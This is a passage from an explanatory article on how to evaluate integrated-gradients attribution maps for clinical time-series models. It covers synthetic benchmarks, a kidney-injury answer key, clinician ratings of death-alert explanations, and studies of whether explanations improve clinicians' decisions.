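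Integrated gradients results also depend on the network. In the dataset with sine waves of different lengths, both networks classified at least 99.7% of the test series correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.14 and 0.17 for the two classes on one network, and 0.51 and 0.68 on the other. Either the method works worse on the first network or that network relies on less of the pattern. The second is quite possible, since *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) notes that some architectures use more of the informative inputs than others.

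The usual argument for synthetic tests, that an accurate network must rely on the hidden pattern, holds only if nothing else separates the classes. Baer (2026) makes this point in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests. In the sine-wave example, standardising each series separately can easily create another difference. A wave of height 2 raises the variance of a series from 1 to 1.4 if it fills 20% of the series, and to 1.8 if it fills 40%. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the surrounding noise to 0.85 times its original size in one class and 0.75 times in the other, so a network could tell the classes apart partly from stretches that the answer key calls irrelevant.

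A network may also need only part of the pattern. Where the pattern was a raised level, Baer and colleagues think the attributions concentrated on the steps where the level jumped. A clinical map could likewise highlight the hour when a patient's pressure dropped to 62 but not the hours when it stayed there. That map would score poorly against an answer key that marked every hour of low pressure, even if the network reacted only to the drop.

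### A clinical definition as the answer key

Real records rarely show which inputs an explanation should highlight, but a label defined by a written rule does. Hardt and colleagues trained models to detect kidney injury every three hours, using the same creatinine and urine criteria as Zhang and colleagues' kidney injury task, with a fixed urine limit of 25 ml an hour. The models detected the condition rather than predicting it, so the values that triggered the label were already in the record. For 100 randomly chosen positive examples, the researchers counted an explanation as correct if its top-ranked result was any recent creatinine or urine value.

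The table shows the outcome and the clinician ratings described in the next part. Temporal integrated gradients is a version of integrated gradients that uses the patient's values at the doctor's last visit as the reference.

| Method | Kidney injury: top result correct | Death alerts: share of top three results that raters found convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.57 [0.47, 0.68] |
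| Odds ratio, new results only | 0.53 | 0.52 [0.42, 0.62] |
| Odds ratio, rise since last visit | 0.40 | 0.52 [0.39, 0.63] |
| Plain gradients | 0.52 | 0.31 [0.23, 0.39] |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.33 [0.23, 0.43] |
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.24 [0.16, 0.33] |

The first two methods differ by two patients out of 100, which is well within chance. An odds ratio comes from counting patients and involves no neural network. For example, if 40 of 100 lactate results above 4 come from patients who died, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 60 of 900 lower results do, the odds are 0.071, and the ratio is about 9. A high lactate gets this weight regardless of how any network uses it. Odds ratios still scored within 0.02 of the best method, so the test mainly measures how well a method finds signs of kidney injury in the data.

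In 45 of the 100 cases, the top result of temporal integrated gradients was neither creatinine nor urine. The network may have relied on related results such as urea, in which case the map was faithful and the answer key too narrow. The reference may also have kept the right answer out of the map, because a urine output of 20 ml an hour satisfies the rule but gets no attribution if it was the same at the last visit. But the scoring was generous in counting a normal creatinine as correct for a patient whose label came from low urine output.

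### What clinicians thought of the highlighted results

No rule exists for predictions of death, so Hardt and colleagues asked one intensive care doctor and two medical students. They assumed that the patient's doctor finished rounds 12 hours after admission, and chose 40 patients whose risk then rose enough by hour 24 to trigger a first alert. Each patient had at least 40 new entries in the record, since a doctor could read a shorter list unaided. The raters saw each method's three highest-ranked results from three different tests, mixed in random order, next to the patient's earlier chart. They labelled more than 800 results in total.

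Clinicians scored each result from 1 to 5 by how strongly it suggested that the patient had got worse since rounds, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct. In the instructions' examples, a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3 scored 5, but a respiratory rate of 32 scored only 4 because staff record respiratory rates inconsistently.

Temporal integrated gradients had the highest precision, 0.57, or about 68 convincing results out of 120. The odds ratios had 0.52, or about 62, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely with that of temporal integrated gradients. A difference of six results is too small to separate the methods, though the overlap doesn't prove they are equal, especially since raters judged both on the same patients. The advantage over attention, plain gradients and random choice is more convincing, because their intervals do not overlap with that of temporal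 integrated gradients. Part of this advantage comes from the question raters were asked. They looked for changes since rounds, and only temporal integrated gradients and some of the odds-ratio methods compare new results with the values known at rounds.

For one patient with suspected sepsis, the predicted risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio highlighted a temperature of 102.8°F, a low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, and the rater found the first two convincing. Temporal integrated gradients highlighted the low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74. Neither pressure would normally call for urgent action, but both had fallen after hours at 72 and 95 respectively, and the rater accepted all three results.

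These ratings give little information about the model that raised the alerts, because Hardt and colleagues explained a separate network. The raters judged whether a result was worrying, which they could have done without any network, so their ratings don't measure faithfulness to the separate network either.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what clinicians expect, and a plausible map may not be faithful to the model. If a mortality model relies mostly on the alarm limits that nurses set, clinicians would still prefer a map that highlights lactate to a faithful map that highlights the alarm limits.

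Researchers often cite agreement with clinical knowledge as support for their attribution maps. Kapur and colleagues write that integrated gradients revealed "alignment with clinical reasoning" in their models of children's transfers. Jang and colleagues point to patients who died and whose highest attributions were on lactate, which doctors associate with mortality. If the maps are faithful, this agreement is reassuring about the model. But it can't show that the maps are faithful, because even a network with random weights can give lactate the highest attribution when the lactate value is extreme.

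Clinicians' disagreement with an attribution map is often more useful than their agreement. When a clinician finds a highly ranked input absurd, either the map or the model is wrong, and a developer can find out which by changing that input and rerunning the model. If a hospital chooses its explanation method by clinicians' approval, it may end up with the one that makes such problems hardest to see.

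A stricter test would establish which inputs the model uses before scoring any attribution map. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this by writing the model themselves. With a trained network, a developer could plant a signal in real hospital records, make the training label depend on it, and confirm that changing the signal changes the prediction while changing other inputs does not. The known answer would then be correct for the network as well as the data.

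### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians may also make worse decisions with an explanation they like. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without help was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

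The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients over a certain age. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps should have helped clinicians notice the problem, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

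In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors for 16 patient cases. A model's suggestions shifted the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not shift them further. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with its influence on their prescriptions. Ratings like those Hardt and colleagues collected may therefore be a poor guide to what clinicians do.

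Neither experiment used integrated gradients on time series. Hardt and colleagues, Kapur and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all applied the method to patients' measurements over time, but none measured clinicians' decisions. In 2019 Hardt and colleagues left for later work whether their explanations help clinicians make decisions and recognise false alerts.

A trial could answer both questions by randomly showing clinicians either the alert alone or the alert with its attribution map, and by including some alerts that the researchers know to be wrong. It would have to count how often clinicians act on correct alerts and how often they dismiss wrong ones, because a map that made every alert more persuasive would raise the first figure and lower the second.
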